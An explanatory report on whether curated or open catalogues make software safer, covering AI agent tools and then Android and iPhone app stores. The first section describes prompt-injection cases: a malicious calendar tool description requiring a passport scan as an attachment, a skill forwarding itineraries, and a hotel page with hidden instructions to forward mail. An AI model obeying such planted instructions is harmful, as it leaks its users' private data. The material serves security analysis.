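# Open and curated tool ecosystems for AI agents: the evidence on security

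## What makes a tool ecosystem open or curated, and how to measure compromise

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by calling tools, with some or all of its user's access rights. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to read a file, send an email or query a database. Outside developers write many of these tools, and users find them in catalogues, meaning any store, registry, marketplace or directory of add-on software. Anyone can publish in an open catalogue without prior approval. In a curated catalogue, the operator approves each item before listing it, through automated checks, human review or both. Phone makers, browser makers and programming communities have run both kinds for many years, and people have argued for about as long over whether approval makes users safer. Agents give the question new importance because a harmful tool can use access that the user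 has already granted.

### Tools, servers, connectors and skills

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard released in November 2024. The protocol's guide for developers, *server concepts*, gives the example of an assistant arranging a week in Barcelona for somebody in New York. The agent has one tool that takes two cities and a date and returns flights, another that blocks out days in a calendar, and another that emails colleagues to say the traveller will be away. One server handles flights and hotels, another the weather, and another the calendar and email.

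The agent's software requests a list of tools from each server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. The language model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The software then sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. Under the Model Context Protocol, tools are designed so that the model can find and invoke them without a human choosing them. Each application's developers decide whether to add approval prompts and activity logs.

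Two of those steps, the description and the result, carry text from the server into the model, which may treat it as instructions. In the Barcelona example, the agent can also read a folder of travel documents that includes a passport scan. A malicious calendar server could therefore supply a tool description that requires the passport file as an attachment.

A connector is an MCP server or similar link that joins an assistant to an outside service. The user signs in to the service and grants permissions. The developer usually runs the connector remotely, in which case the server's code never reaches the user's machine. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a single text file with a short header. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistant, published the format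 as an open standard in December 2025. A travel skill might tell the agent to check the employer's spending limit before booking and to prefer direct flights, but it could also tell the agent to send a copy of every itinerary to a stranger. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of a skill is natural language, so the danger often lies in what the text tells a capable agent to do rather than in a malicious program file.

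Harm can also occur when none of the tools is malicious. A hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's mail, and an ordinary search tool would return them to the agent along with the room prices. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. No catalogue lists the hotel's page, so approving catalogue items does not stop the attack at its source.

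### What an operator does when it curates

Curation consists of several controls, and an operator can adopt some without the others. *Appstore security* (Dekker and Hogben, 2011), written for the European Union's network security agency, similarly lists five defences: app review, reputation, remote revocation, device security, and "walled gardens" that shut out other stores. Agent catalogues need a somewhat finer list.

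The earliest control is proof of the publisher's identity. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers to this official open listing of MCP servers must prove control of a GitHub account or an internet domain, which then becomes part of the server's name. Users can see who published a server, but not whether it is safe. Google is applying the same control to apps on Android phones, including those from outside its own store. Google (2025) argued that attackers hide behind anonymity and impersonate real developers, and that registration would hinder repeat offenders. Identity checks do little against publisher takeover, in which someone gains control of a trusted publisher's account or project and ships a harmful update, because the update is published under the genuine name.

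The depth of review before listing varies widely. Google (2018) described a risk scorer that examines every app before it reaches Google Play and passes suspicious ones to a human analyst. Anthropic scans each connector automatically for policy compliance before listing it in the Claude directory with a "Community" label. Some popular connectors then go through a slower review, in which staff run a functional test of each tool, and earn a "Verified" label. Anthropic's directory policy requires developers to supply a test account with sample data. The functional test does not look for malice, however, and Anthropic tells users that verification "isn't a security audit".

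An item can also undergo a post-approval change, meaning that its behaviour changes after its review through an update, a remote server or content it fetches. Hosting and signing limit such changes. An operator that hosts the files can make sure that users receive the version it examined. A digital signature ties later versions to the same key. Android, for example, installs an update only if it carries the signature of the app already on the phone. This works only while the key stays secret. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, found that about 1.8 million of 12 million phones had apps signed with Android's publicly known test keys, which anyone could have used.

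Many agent catalogues don't host the tools they list. The MCP Registry holds only descriptions that point to packages elsewhere, and some skill marketplaces link to folders on GitHub. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) traced 121 listed skills to seven abandoned GitHub projects. An attacker could have registered those projects' names again, and the old listings would then have delivered the attacker's files. A catalogue can hardly host a remote connector at all, because the developer runs the server and can change its tools at any time after review.

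Rankings and labels influence which items people choose. The Claude directory ranks connectors by usage, and Anthropic makes every entry eligible for suggestion during a chat. A Community connector triggers a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth, but once connected, its tools have whatever access the user grants, as with any other connector. Dekker and Hogben doubted that popularity is much evidence of safety, because most people rate an app for what it does and attackers can inflate download counts.

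An operator can keep checking tools after listing them. Google's *On-device protections* describes daily scans of every app on an Android phone, whatever its source. The response to a malicious tool depends on whether the operator can control installed copies. The maintainers of the MCP Registry can manually remove a malicious server from the list, which stops new users from finding it there but leaves existing installations running. Remote disabling also stops installed copies, and Google uses it for the more harmful apps.

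The last control is to block other sources. An exclusive gate is a curated catalogue that is the only permitted source of software on its platform. Without one, users can sideload, meaning install an app from outside the platform's official store. Android still allows sideloading but is making it harder. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that installing an unverified app takes several steps and a 24-hour wait under rules that began in four countries in September 2026 and go global in January 2027. Claude users can add any connector by pasting in its address, whether or not it is listed, but on company plans an owner decides which connectors staff can use. Dekker and Hogben saw a risk at both extremes. If outside installation is easy, attackers bypass the good store, and if it is impossible, some users disable the restriction and lose the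 platform's other protections too.

Six catalogues show how freely operators mix these controls. None of the six is an exclusive gate.

| Catalogue | Proof of identity | Review before listing | Where the item sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain | None of the code | Package registries or the developer's server |
| Skills.sh (skills) | None | None; a skill appears after a user downloads it, with outside scanners' results | GitHub |
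| SkillsDirectory (skills) | GitHub login | Moderation and a rule-based scan | Mostly GitHub |
| ClawHub (skills) | GitHub login | Automated scans and a verdict | ClawHub |
| Claude connectors directory | Developer must confirm control of its endpoints | Automated scan; functional tests for Verified items | Usually the developer's server |
| Google Play | Developer verification | Automated analysis, with an analyst for suspicious apps | Google |

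"Open" and "curated" are the ends of a range, and a catalogue can be more open on one control than on another. The MCP Registry is open by any ordinary definition, but it requires technical proof of domain ownership, which the Claude directory does not.

### What to count

Compromise means actual harm to a user's data, accounts, money or machine through an installed item. Almost no public data set counts compromises directly. Most count suspicious items, so estimates of compromise depend a good deal on how one infers harm from those counts.

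A malicious item is one that somebody built or altered to harm its user, while a vulnerable item was built without harmful intent but has a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The two need different controls. An identity check may deter a fraudster, but it doesn't prevent a careless programmer's mistakes. Some items are hard to classify. Kotzias and colleagues separate malware from "potentially unwanted programs", such as apps that show excessive advertising, but acknowledge that security firms draw the line in different places. ClawHub gave a malicious verdict to a browser-automation skill that openly promoted getting past bot detection. A marketplace has good reason to refuse such a skill, but the person who installs it need not be its victim, so a count of compromised users should leave it out.

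The measured rate of compromise also depends on the denominator. A rate per listed item gives the share of a catalogue that is bad, a rate per install gives the chance that a given installation is bad, and a rate per user gives the share of people who have encountered at least one bad item over some period. These measures can lead to different conclusions. In the phone data that Kotzias and colleagues studied, unwanted programs made up 60% of the bad app files and malware 40%, yet each reached about 11% of devices. Grouping items also changes the rate. Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner had flagged 19% of the skills on Skills.sh, but 46% of the code repositories behind them contained a flagged skill, because many repositories hold several skills.

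What a user population suffers in total follows from a short formula:

$$\text{expected compromises} = \sum_i n_i \times p_i \times h_i$$

For each item *i*, *n* is the number of installs, *p* is the probability that the item is malicious, and *h* is the probability that an install does harm if the item is malicious. The sum covers all items from all sources. The same sum works for vulnerable items if *p* is instead the probability that an attacker exploits the flaw.

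Each control acts on a term in the formula. Identity checks and review lower *p*. Ranking and labels shift *n* from doubtful items to better ones. Removal also lowers *n* by cutting exposure time, which is how long a malicious item stays available. An item that gains 200 installs a day collects 600 if it is removed after three days and 6,000 if it is removed after thirty. Remote disabling lowers *h* if it happens before the damage. Limits that a phone or an agent places on what any add-on may access also lower *h*, and for agents these limits may matter more than anything the catalogue does.

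A count of bad items can mislead because the harm from each one depends on how often it is installed. Installs are very uneven. Among the hijackable skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found on Skills.sh, the median had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. Rare compromises of popular items are even harder to observe. An honest tool with a million installs and a 1 in 10,000 chance of publisher takeover this year adds 100 expected malicious installs, as many as a tool with 100 installs that is certainly malicious. But in nearly every year the popular tool causes no harm, and a one-year study would probably rate it as safe.

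### An invented example

Imagine a platform with one curated store and one open catalogue. All the figures are made up.

| | Curated store | Open catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Listed items | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Malicious items | 100 (0.5%) | 500 (1%) |
| Installs | 9,500,000 | 500,000 |
| Malicious installs | 19,000 (0.2%) | 10,000 (2%) |
| Installs per user | 20 | 2 |
| Users who meet a malicious item | about 4% | about 4% |

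The curated store is the platform's main source of malware, with 19,000 of the 29,000 malicious installs (66%), but only because it supplies 95% of all installs. Its rate of malicious installs is the lowest by a factor of ten. Kotzias and colleagues found the same pattern on real phones.

In the other rows, the store looks only twice as safe per listed item and no safer per user. The advantage disappears per user because the store's customers install ten times as many tools. If installs are independent, twenty at 0.2% and two at 2% both give a roughly 4% chance of at least one bad result. Someone deciding where to get one particular tool needs the rate per install, while an insurer or a regulator might care more about the rate per user. With an *h* of one half in both places, the formula gives 9,500 expected compromises through the store and 5,000 through the open catalogue.

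If the open catalogue's 500,000 installs had gone through the store, 1,000 of them would have been malicious instead of 10,000, but only if the store's rate stayed at 0.2% with the catalogue's users, items and attackers. This is the claim people usually want to make for curation.

### How the figures go wrong

The most common error is to count a scanner's flag as malware. In the study by Holzbauer and colleagues, scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of agent skills. The researchers then checked 2,887 flagged cases against the surrounding software project and found only 15 suspicious. Their check may be too lenient, since a careful attacker can build a respectable-looking project around a bad skill. Still, the gap is wide enough that a raw flag rate reflects the scanner more than the catalogue. Antivirus engines, which are older and better tested, have the same problem to a lesser degree.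 Kotzias and colleagues called an app unwanted if enough engines flagged it. When they required two engines, 24.3% of phones had encountered an unwanted app within four months; when they required fourteen, 10.0% had. Both thresholds are within the range that earlier research recommends. The percentages count encounters rather than harm, and every phone in the sample ran a security product that warned its owner.

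Detection rates also differ between sources. Kotzias and colleagues had antivirus reports for only 13% of the app files in their data and treated the rest as clean, so their totals are lower bounds. A catalogue that is inspected more closely than another will appear worse. This problem is more serious for agent tools, because researchers can download and read a skill but cannot read the code of a connector on somebody else's server. A directory of remote connectors may therefore have no known malicious entries only because it is hard to inspect.

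People who install apps from different sources also differ in other ways. Google's 2018 report compared phones that install only from Google Play with phones that also install from elsewhere. The second group may contain more people looking for pirated games, or more people in countries where the official store is hard to reach, who might encounter more malware under any rules. Their phones also hold apps from Google Play, so the report does not compare one store with another. Isolating the store's effect would require following similar users whose access changed for some outside reason, and such data are scarce.

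Much of the evidence comes from operators reporting on themselves. When Google announced developer verification in August 2025, it wrote that it had found "over 50 times more malware from internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. Google's *Android developer verification* later put the multiple at over 90. Google gives no unit for either figure, and fifty times more malicious files is a very different claim from fifty times the rate per install. The rise from 50 to 90 could mean more malware outside the store, less inside it, or a better scanner. Google's transparency report is clearer, since it defines its measure as the share of protected devices with at least one harmful app from Google Play over a rolling twelve months. But Google both reviews apps for the store and decides which ones count as harmful. Security vendors, by contrast, have an interest in reporting high numbers, which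 help them sell scanners.

Attackers also respond to controls. Suppose the store in the invented example tightens its review and its malicious installs fall from 19,000 to 9,000. Some of the attackers move to the open catalogue, where malicious installs rise from 10,000 to 16,000. The share of installs that are malicious was 10 times higher in the catalogue than in the store, and is now about 34 times higher. The store's malicious installs have fallen by more than half, but the total across the platform has fallen by only 14%, from 29,000 to 25,000. If the attackers give up altogether instead, the store's stricter review may also protect people who never use it. Distinguishing these outcomes requires counting malicious installs across every source the same users draw on, whether they come from new malicious listings or takeovers of trusted publishers.

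## Android: Google Play compared with other app sources

Android comes closest to allowing such a count because an Android phone can install apps from Google Play, the phone maker's own store, an independent store, a web page or a file sent in a chat, and the system usually records which program installed each app. iPhones have had only one store for most of their history, so there was no other source to compare it with.

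### Where 12 million phones got their apps

Kotzias and colleagues obtained that record through an antivirus product whose customers had agreed to share data. When the product checked an app file, it reported the file's fingerprint, the key used to sign it and, where Android provided it, the name of the program that installed it. The data cover June to September 2019 and include 1.7 billion installs. The phones came from nearly every country, but more than half were in the United States, India and Japan, while China and Indonesia were underrepresented relative to their populations.

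The researchers counted an app file as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, whether as malware or as something milder such as adware. By this definition, 18.3% of the phones encountered at least one unwanted app in the four months. To compare sources, they sorted the installing programs into twelve kinds. A harmful installer can use the name of a legitimate store, so they limited the main analysis to the 413 million installs for which they could also recover the installer's signing key. Repeating the analysis on all 1.7 billion installs gave very similar results.

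| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of app files | Risk per install (Google Play = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Alternative markets | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Backup and phone-cloning apps | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Package installers (mostly manual installs) | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | about 19 |
| Bloatware from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | about 19 |
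| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% | shares too small |
| Company device management | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | shares too small |

The last column is each source's share of unwanted installs divided by its share of all installs, scaled so that Google Play equals 1.

Google Play delivered more than six times as many unwanted installs as all the alternative markets together, because nearly everyone uses it. But an install from Google Play was less likely to be unwanted than one from any other major source.

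Kotzias and colleagues call alternative markets five times riskier than Play. That is true of the files the markets delivered, but the gap is less than half as large per install, because Play's bad files, though rare, had spread unusually widely. Necro, a program that installs other malware, reached 680,000 of the phones through only 985 distinct files. Researchers had found it inside popular apps on Google Play, including the document scanner CamScanner, whose developers said it had arrived with a third party's advertising code.

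Based on these shares, unwanted installs on these phones would have fallen by roughly 16% if every install from an alternative market or by hand had come through Play and carried Play's risk. That reduction would have been worthwhile, but the estimate assumes that Play's rate would have held with the extra users and developers. The two thirds of unwanted installs that already came through Play would have remained. Some of the rest came from programs that the phone's owner never chose. Bloatware often comes preinstalled with system privileges, and Kotzias and colleagues suspect that advertisers pay for the apps it adds. Backups carried other unwanted apps from an old phone to its replacement.

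Risk varies widely among app sources outside Google Play. Only 0.7% of the files from Amazon's store were unwanted, close to Google Play's 0.6%. Vivo's store had 0.9% and Xiaomi's 1.1%, but the Iranian market Bazaar had 10.5% and Huawei's store 11.7%. Paid placement could also have a low rate. IronSource, an advertising company that app makers pay to get their apps onto new phones, averaged 0.3% across its Android installers. The equivalent figure for its Windows service had been 81%. Kotzias and colleagues credit the low Android rate to IronSource's vetting of advertisers, so a source can have a low rate without Google checking its apps.

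Google Play has been hard to reach in China since late 2010, and hundreds of millions of people there use other markets. In an earlier and larger study, *Beyond Google Play*, Wang and colleagues (2018) compared more than 6.2 million apps from Google Play and 16 Chinese markets. Play did better on every dimension they studied, and they attributed this to Google's efforts against bad apps. Their study describes the apps the stores offered, not how often people installed them. The stores also attracted different developers, and 57% of those on Google Play published on none of the Chinese markets. Part of Play's lead may therefore come from having more honest applicants rather than stricter review.

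### Google's multiples

Google's recent multiples for malware outside Play are far larger, at over 50 and then over 90. The first comes from *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025), in which Frey, a Google vice president, compared Play with "internet-sideloaded sources". Google uses that phrase elsewhere, as in *Launching enhanced fraud protection pilot in India*, for web browsers, messaging apps and file managers. If it means the same here, the figure doesn't cover Samsung's or Amazon's store.

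Google's second figure, published in March 2026, is for "sideloaded sources" and drops the word "internet" from the earlier wording. The two figures may therefore cover different sets of apps, so the rise between them can't be read as a trend. Neither post gives the number of apps or phones examined, the period covered, or the definition of malware.

Older figures with a stated denominator are much lower. In its report for 2018, Google found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play. The rate was eight times as high on devices that also installed apps from elsewhere, which works out to about 0.64%. In Kotzias and colleagues' data, a file from a browser was about six times as likely to be unwanted as one from Play, and the largest gap per install was about nineteenfold.

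Sideloaded malware may have become more common since 2019, but the choice of unit could also account for much of the difference. Google reports that its scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play in 2025. An attacker can evade detection by altering a file slightly for each batch of victims, and if every variant counts as a new app, one fraud can add thousands to the total. An app on Play has one listing and far fewer versions. If Google counted files this way, a fiftyfold gap in malware could coexist with a roughly eightfold gap in the share of phones affected. Play is safer than the open web in every published comparison, but how much safer is uncertain.

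### Blocking risky installs in Singapore

Android had long warned people about suspicious downloads, but scammers coached their victims to ignore the warnings. According to Google (2024), the scammer usually invents an urgent money problem or a chance of quick profit, then persuades the victim to switch off the phone's safeguards and install an app. The victim ends up revealing passwords and security codes or sending money to the scammer.

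In February 2024 Google began a pilot with Singapore's government that replaced the warning with a block. Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, blocks apps it classifies as risky when they come from a browser, a messaging app or a file manager. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, the phone also displays a message explaining why it blocked the app. Users can still install other apps from the same sources.

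Later that year, Google's *How we're strengthening online safety in Singapore* reported nearly 900,000 blocked attempts to install apps on more than 200,000 devices. Many of the apps imitated popular messaging apps. That is an average of four or five attempts per device, so the number of devices is the better guide to how many people the block affected. The count of blocks doesn't show how many of those people avoided fraud or whether losses to fraud fell, because some of the apps may have been harmless, some users would have backed out anyway, and some scammers will have tried another method.

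Google nevertheless treated the pilot as a success and extended it to Thailand, Brazil and India. In April 2026, Google (2026) announced the same protection for all Android users in Malaysia.

### How developer verification works

Blocking an app doesn't stop its developer from releasing another under a new name, and developer verification is aimed at people who would do this. Google confirms who the developer is but doesn't review the app. Frey compared verification to an airport's identity check, which is separate from the screening of bags.

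The process runs as follows:

1. The developer opens an account with Google. Those who publish only outside Google Play use a new Android Developer Console, and the rest use their existing Play account. A full account requires proof of identity, and developers outside Play also pay a registration fee.
2. The developer registers each app's package name, the identifier by which Android recognises it.
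3. To prove ownership, the developer supplies a copy of the app signed with its private key, as Google's *Elevating Android security to keep it open and safe* explains. Google now has a link between the name, the key and the account.
4. When someone installs an app, a system service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered it. If so, installation proceeds as before.
5. If not, the user must either install the app from a computer with the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for programmers, or go through what Google calls the advanced flow.

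According to Simons, a user of the advanced flow has to switch on a setting in the developer options, authenticate, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours, and then return to allow unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely. The flow is deliberately slow, so a scammer who relies on panic has to keep the victim persuaded for a whole day. The news site Android Authority reported in August 2026 that the flow also applies to updates. A user who later turns the setting off will therefore stop receiving normal updates for unregistered apps, and those updates may include security fixes.

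Students and hobbyists can get a free account that requires no government identification. Google first let them share apps with 20 devices and has since raised the limit to 50.

The rules took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google's March timetable had covered every app installed in those countries, but by June Google had limited the start to seven participating stores: its own and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with the same seven stores and will reach all other sources over several months. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs.

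As of early December 2026, the check does not yet cover apps that people get through chat links, although these are the apps Google mainly cites to justify it. Any effect on them will show up in 2027 at the earliest.

Some older evidence bears on whether verifying developers will work. Kotzias and colleagues looked at 4.1 million keys that developers had used to sign apps. For 86% of the keys, none of the signed files were unwanted, and for 13% all of them were. If bad apps come mostly from developers who make nothing else, then excluding those developers should prevent a lot of harm while removing few legitimate apps. But developers can create new keys for free, and new accounts may not cost much either. One publisher in the same data, which had some unwanted apps, spread its products over at least six Google Play accounts with different names. Google has required verification on Play since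 2023, and Frey says it helps stop such people but gives no figures.

### The dispute over verification

The sharpest opposition came from F-Droid, a non-profit catalogue that is itself curated. It distributes only free and open-source apps, and reviews them to keep out advertisements and trackers. In September 2025, F-Droid argued that it could not force the apps' developers to register with Google, and that it could not register the apps in its own name because that would amount to seizing exclusive rights to distribute other people's work. It predicted that the rule would "end the F-Droid project". *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) quotes a board member, Marc Prud'hommeaux, calling the rule a "choke point".

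In *Let's talk security*, Google replied that sideloading "is not going away" and that verified developers may distribute their apps wherever they like. This does not address F-Droid's complaint, which concerns developers who will not or cannot verify. Google has since published a guide to registering apps in open-source catalogues, and the advanced flow lets users install unregistered apps. F-Droid's prediction that it would end therefore looks too strong. Still, a rule that Google designed to stop anonymous scammers may make new users wait a day to install an unregistered app from a catalogue that reviews its apps.

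Developers can also have legitimate reasons to stay anonymous. CommonsWare's *Uncomfortable Questions About Android Developer Verification* (2025) raises the case of ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents. Its developer received threats of federal prosecution, and his wife lost her government job. A developer planning a similar app for Android might reasonably want to stay anonymous. Google's hobbyist account doesn't require an identity document, but an app for the general public would soon exceed the account's 50-device limit. Users could still install the app through the advanced flow, if they were willing to go through it.

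The campaign Keep Android Open objects to the whole arrangement. It says that people bought Android phones on the promise that they could run any software, and that Google will "irrevocably" block this right. Because of the advanced flow, that claim is currently inaccurate. The campaign's objection to the concentration of power is stronger, because Google runs the largest store and will also keep the register on which its competitors' apps depend. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a poll of an Android news site's readers in which 82% of respondents thought the new process excessive or said that it made Android less open. These enthusiasts are unlikely to be the people whom phone scammers can most easily deceive.

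Critics also say that the new rules do not address malware on Google Play itself, which millions of users encounter. Android Authority (2026) made this argument in March, and F-Droid had already made much the same point. Two cases from October 2026 support them. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Google Play Removes Chrome Impersonator With 100K+ Downloads*, reports that Google removed an app posing as its Chrome browser after more than 100,000 downloads. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 1,900 adware apps. McAfee sells phone security software, and adware is less harmful than the theft of bank details. But Play's review had let the fake apps through, and their publishers had presumably also met its identity requirement.

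The critics are counting the total malware that comes from Play, while Google's multiples compare the risk of installing from Play with the risk of installing from other sources. Both can be right, as the 2019 data showed. Play already has verification and still has malware, which limits how much verification can add elsewhere but is no reason to leave other sources as they are.

### Who installs from outside Play

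Differences in who uses each source also affect all these comparisons. Kotzias and colleagues suspect that some people who install apps by hand know what they are getting. Their unwanted category includes tools that unlock a phone's protected system files, which some owners want even though antivirus engines flag them. These people would want the same software even if they were sent to Google Play, so the nineteenfold gap for manual installs overstates the danger to an ordinary user who installs an app by hand once.

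Google's eightfold gap between phones has a similar weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that people who sideload are three times as likely as others to pick up a harmful app wherever they get their software. If they had used only Play, their phones would have had a harmful-app rate of 0.24% in 2018. The actual rate was about 0.64%, so the outside sources would have raised it less than threefold.

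Other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction. Every phone that Kotzias and colleagues studied had an antivirus product, which could stop an unwanted installer before it brought in more apps. The researchers expected unprotected phones to fare somewhat worse. In the scams that prompted the Singapore pilot, the fraudster chooses the source and directs the victim to it. Those victims might never have sideloaded anything otherwise, so their losses owe more to sideloading being available than to their own habits. Blocking it could protect them, unless the fraudster finds another method.

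The staged introduction of Google's controls is an outside change in access that could help separate these effects. Researchers could compare the share of phones with a harmful app from any source, before and after a control was introduced, in countries that got it early and in similar countries that got it later. Google has the data. It chose the first four countries for verification because fraudulent apps had hit them especially hard, so the comparison would need to account for the fact that an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one even without intervention.

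## Apple: the exclusive App Store and its opening in Europe and Japan

Google lets Android owners choose where they get apps and tries to make the riskier sources safer. Apple let ordinary iPhone owners get apps only through its App Store from 2008, when the store opened, until 2024, when European law forced a change. That change offers a chance to see how much exclusivity itself adds to security, apart from the iPhone's other protections.

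### How the gate works

Developers who enrol with Apple receive a certificate for signing apps, and iPhones run only code signed with an Apple-issued certificate. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, this is meant to ensure that every app comes from a known and approved source and that nobody has tampered with it.

The developer then submits the app, and later every update, to App Review. Software scans each submission for known malware. A human reviewer checks that the app works as described and that the access it requests makes sense, so a tic-tac-toe game that requests camera access may fail review. Apple said in 2021 that it completed 96% of reviews within 24 hours.

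Once installed, an app runs in a sandbox, which prevents it from reading other apps' data. It can use the microphone, contacts or photos only if the user agrees. If Apple finds that an app is harmful, it can remove the app from the store, close the developer's account and revoke certificates. Removing an app from the store usually leaves installed copies in place.

Of these controls, only review depends on the store, because the phone itself enforces signing and the sandbox. James Mickens, a computer scientist testifying against Apple in 2021, told the court that the sandbox restricts a malicious app however it reaches the device, Courthouse News reported. A low malware rate on iPhones could therefore have little to do with review.

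The sandbox has a weakness, though, because it leaves the user to decide what an app can access. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave the example of a fake dating app that asks for access to photos, encrypts them and demands a ransom. The user has agreed to each step, so the operating system has nothing to block. A reviewer who compares the app with its description has some chance of noticing the deception.

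### What Epic v. Apple put on record

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 for the right to distribute apps outside the App Store. Apple defended the store's exclusivity largely on security grounds, and the trial in May 2021 revealed evidence about App Review that Apple does not normally publish.

Epic Games (2021) called App Review "cursory" in its proposed findings, while Apple's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2021) described it as "robust". Epic argued that the operating system provides most of the security and that Apple had never analysed whether other stores would create security problems.

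The evidence could not settle how much App Review improves security. A former head of App Review put its error rate at about 15% in 2015, which the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered relatively small. But nobody broke those errors down by type, and letting through a malicious app matters far more than letting through a harmless one that breaks a content rule. Epic pointed to scams and other bad apps that had passed review. The judge answered that such examples do not show how many more bad apps there would have been without review.

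Both sides also cited the Mac as evidence, and it comes close to a controlled comparison with the iPhone. Apple makes both, and their operating systems share a kernel, or core, but Mac owners may install software from anywhere. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, apps from outside the store must be signed by their developer and notarized to run under the default settings. On the Mac, notarization is an automated malware scan with no human reviewer, and users can override the warning about an app that isn't notarized.

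Federighi testified that the iPhone had set "a dramatically higher bar for customer protection" that the Mac was failing to meet, as MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2021) reported. He said 110 instances of malware had got through on the Mac in 2020 despite notarization. Epic replied that Apple had always told customers the Mac was secure. It also produced documents from the iPhone's early development in which Apple considered letting developers distribute signed apps themselves.

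The judge gave Federighi's comparison little weight. Before the trial, Federighi had said that he had no data on the relative rates of malware, and at trial he acknowledged that Apple collected malware data only from Macs, so there is no iPhone figure to compare with the 110 for Macs. Even if a difference were proven, it would be hard to attribute to app review, because many Mac programs from outside the store run without a sandbox, and people use phones and computers differently.

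The judge found that exclusive distribution did make iPhones safer, mainly by blocking apps that deceive their users. But she also found that Apple could get the same benefit without exclusivity by reviewing an app and returning it to the developer to distribute anywhere. Apple still won most of the competition law case, and Fortune (2023) reported that it largely won the appeal too.

### Malware that passed review

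The App Store's largest known security failure dates from 2015. Unknown attackers added malicious code to Xcode, the program that developers use to build iPhone apps, and posted the altered copy on forums. Developers in China downloaded it because Apple's servers were slow there, and unknowingly built the malware, called XcodeGhost, into their apps. Identity checks and signing did not stop it because honest developers were submitting their own apps under their own names.

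Outside estimates of the number of infected apps varied widely. The security firm Qihoo 360 counted 344 (Fortune, 2015), while other researchers at the time put the number at around 4,000, according to Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*. Apple's internal emails, which became public only through the Epic trial, listed more than 2,500, downloaded 203 million times by 128 million customers. The emails mark these totals "LTD", probably for "life to date", in which case they include downloads from before the infection.

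XcodeGhost collected details such as the device's name, type and network information. Apple said it had no information that anyone had used the malware maliciously. In the formula for expected compromises, the number of installs was very large, but the probability of harm from each was apparently low.

SparkCat was more dangerous to the people it reached. It searched photo galleries for screenshots of recovery phrases, the lists of words that unlock a cryptocurrency wallet. Kaspersky (2025), a security company, found it in messaging, food delivery and other apps on both the App Store and Google Play, where it had been active since at least March 2024, or about eleven months. The infected Google Play apps had been downloaded more than 242,000 times, a Kaspersky figure that Schneier (2025) repeated in *Screenshot-Reading Malware*. There is no equivalent figure for the App Store.

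Apple and Google removed the apps, but the malware came back. ThaiCERT's *New Spyware “SparkKitty” Found on App Store and Play Store* (2025) describes similar photo-stealing malware in both stores in June 2025. In April 2026 Kaspersky (2026) reported a new variant of SparkCat in two App Store apps and one on Google Play. Kaspersky has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells phone security software, but the same malware got through both stores more than once, despite the App Store's exclusivity.

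The most serious case of 2026 was UltraMob, spyware that Osservatorio Nessuno's *UltraMob* (2026) links to an Italian surveillance company. It was on the App Store inside MySupport, an app for checking mobile coverage, from April 2 until October 7, when Apple removed it after the researchers reported it (*UltraMob, spyware listed on the App Store for about six months*, 2026). MySupport had fewer than 5,000 downloads (ThreatRoundup, *Italian Spyware Posed as a Signal Checker on Apple’s App Store*, 2026), and the researchers found no victims.

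UltraMob got past each control in a different way:

- **Identity.** Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian digital rights group, thinks a small company, since closed, probably served to pass Apple's developer verification.
- **Review.** The spyware stayed inactive until the user entered a code for a "Pro" version and ran a separate set of automated steps. Someone who simply tried out the app would have seen a coverage checker. Apple published eleven versions, and the researchers confirmed the spyware in the last four.
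- **Sandbox.** An "audio test" asked the user to repeat numbers aloud, which gave the app the microphone. Tools for deleting duplicates obtained the contacts and photos. WhatsApp data required an actual flaw in the sandbox, as Tsai (2026), in *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store*, points out.

These are the deceptions that human review is supposed to catch. Yet Apple's controls did make the attack harder. People downloaded the Android version from copies of mobile carriers' support pages, and TechSpot's *Spyware disguised as a network utility app sat on Apple's App Store* (2026) notes that it was never on Google Play. For iPhones, the attackers needed a registered company, a working app and a way to hide its purpose from Apple. That effort may deter an attacker who wants thousands of random victims, but it evidently doesn't deter a company that sells spyware to governments.

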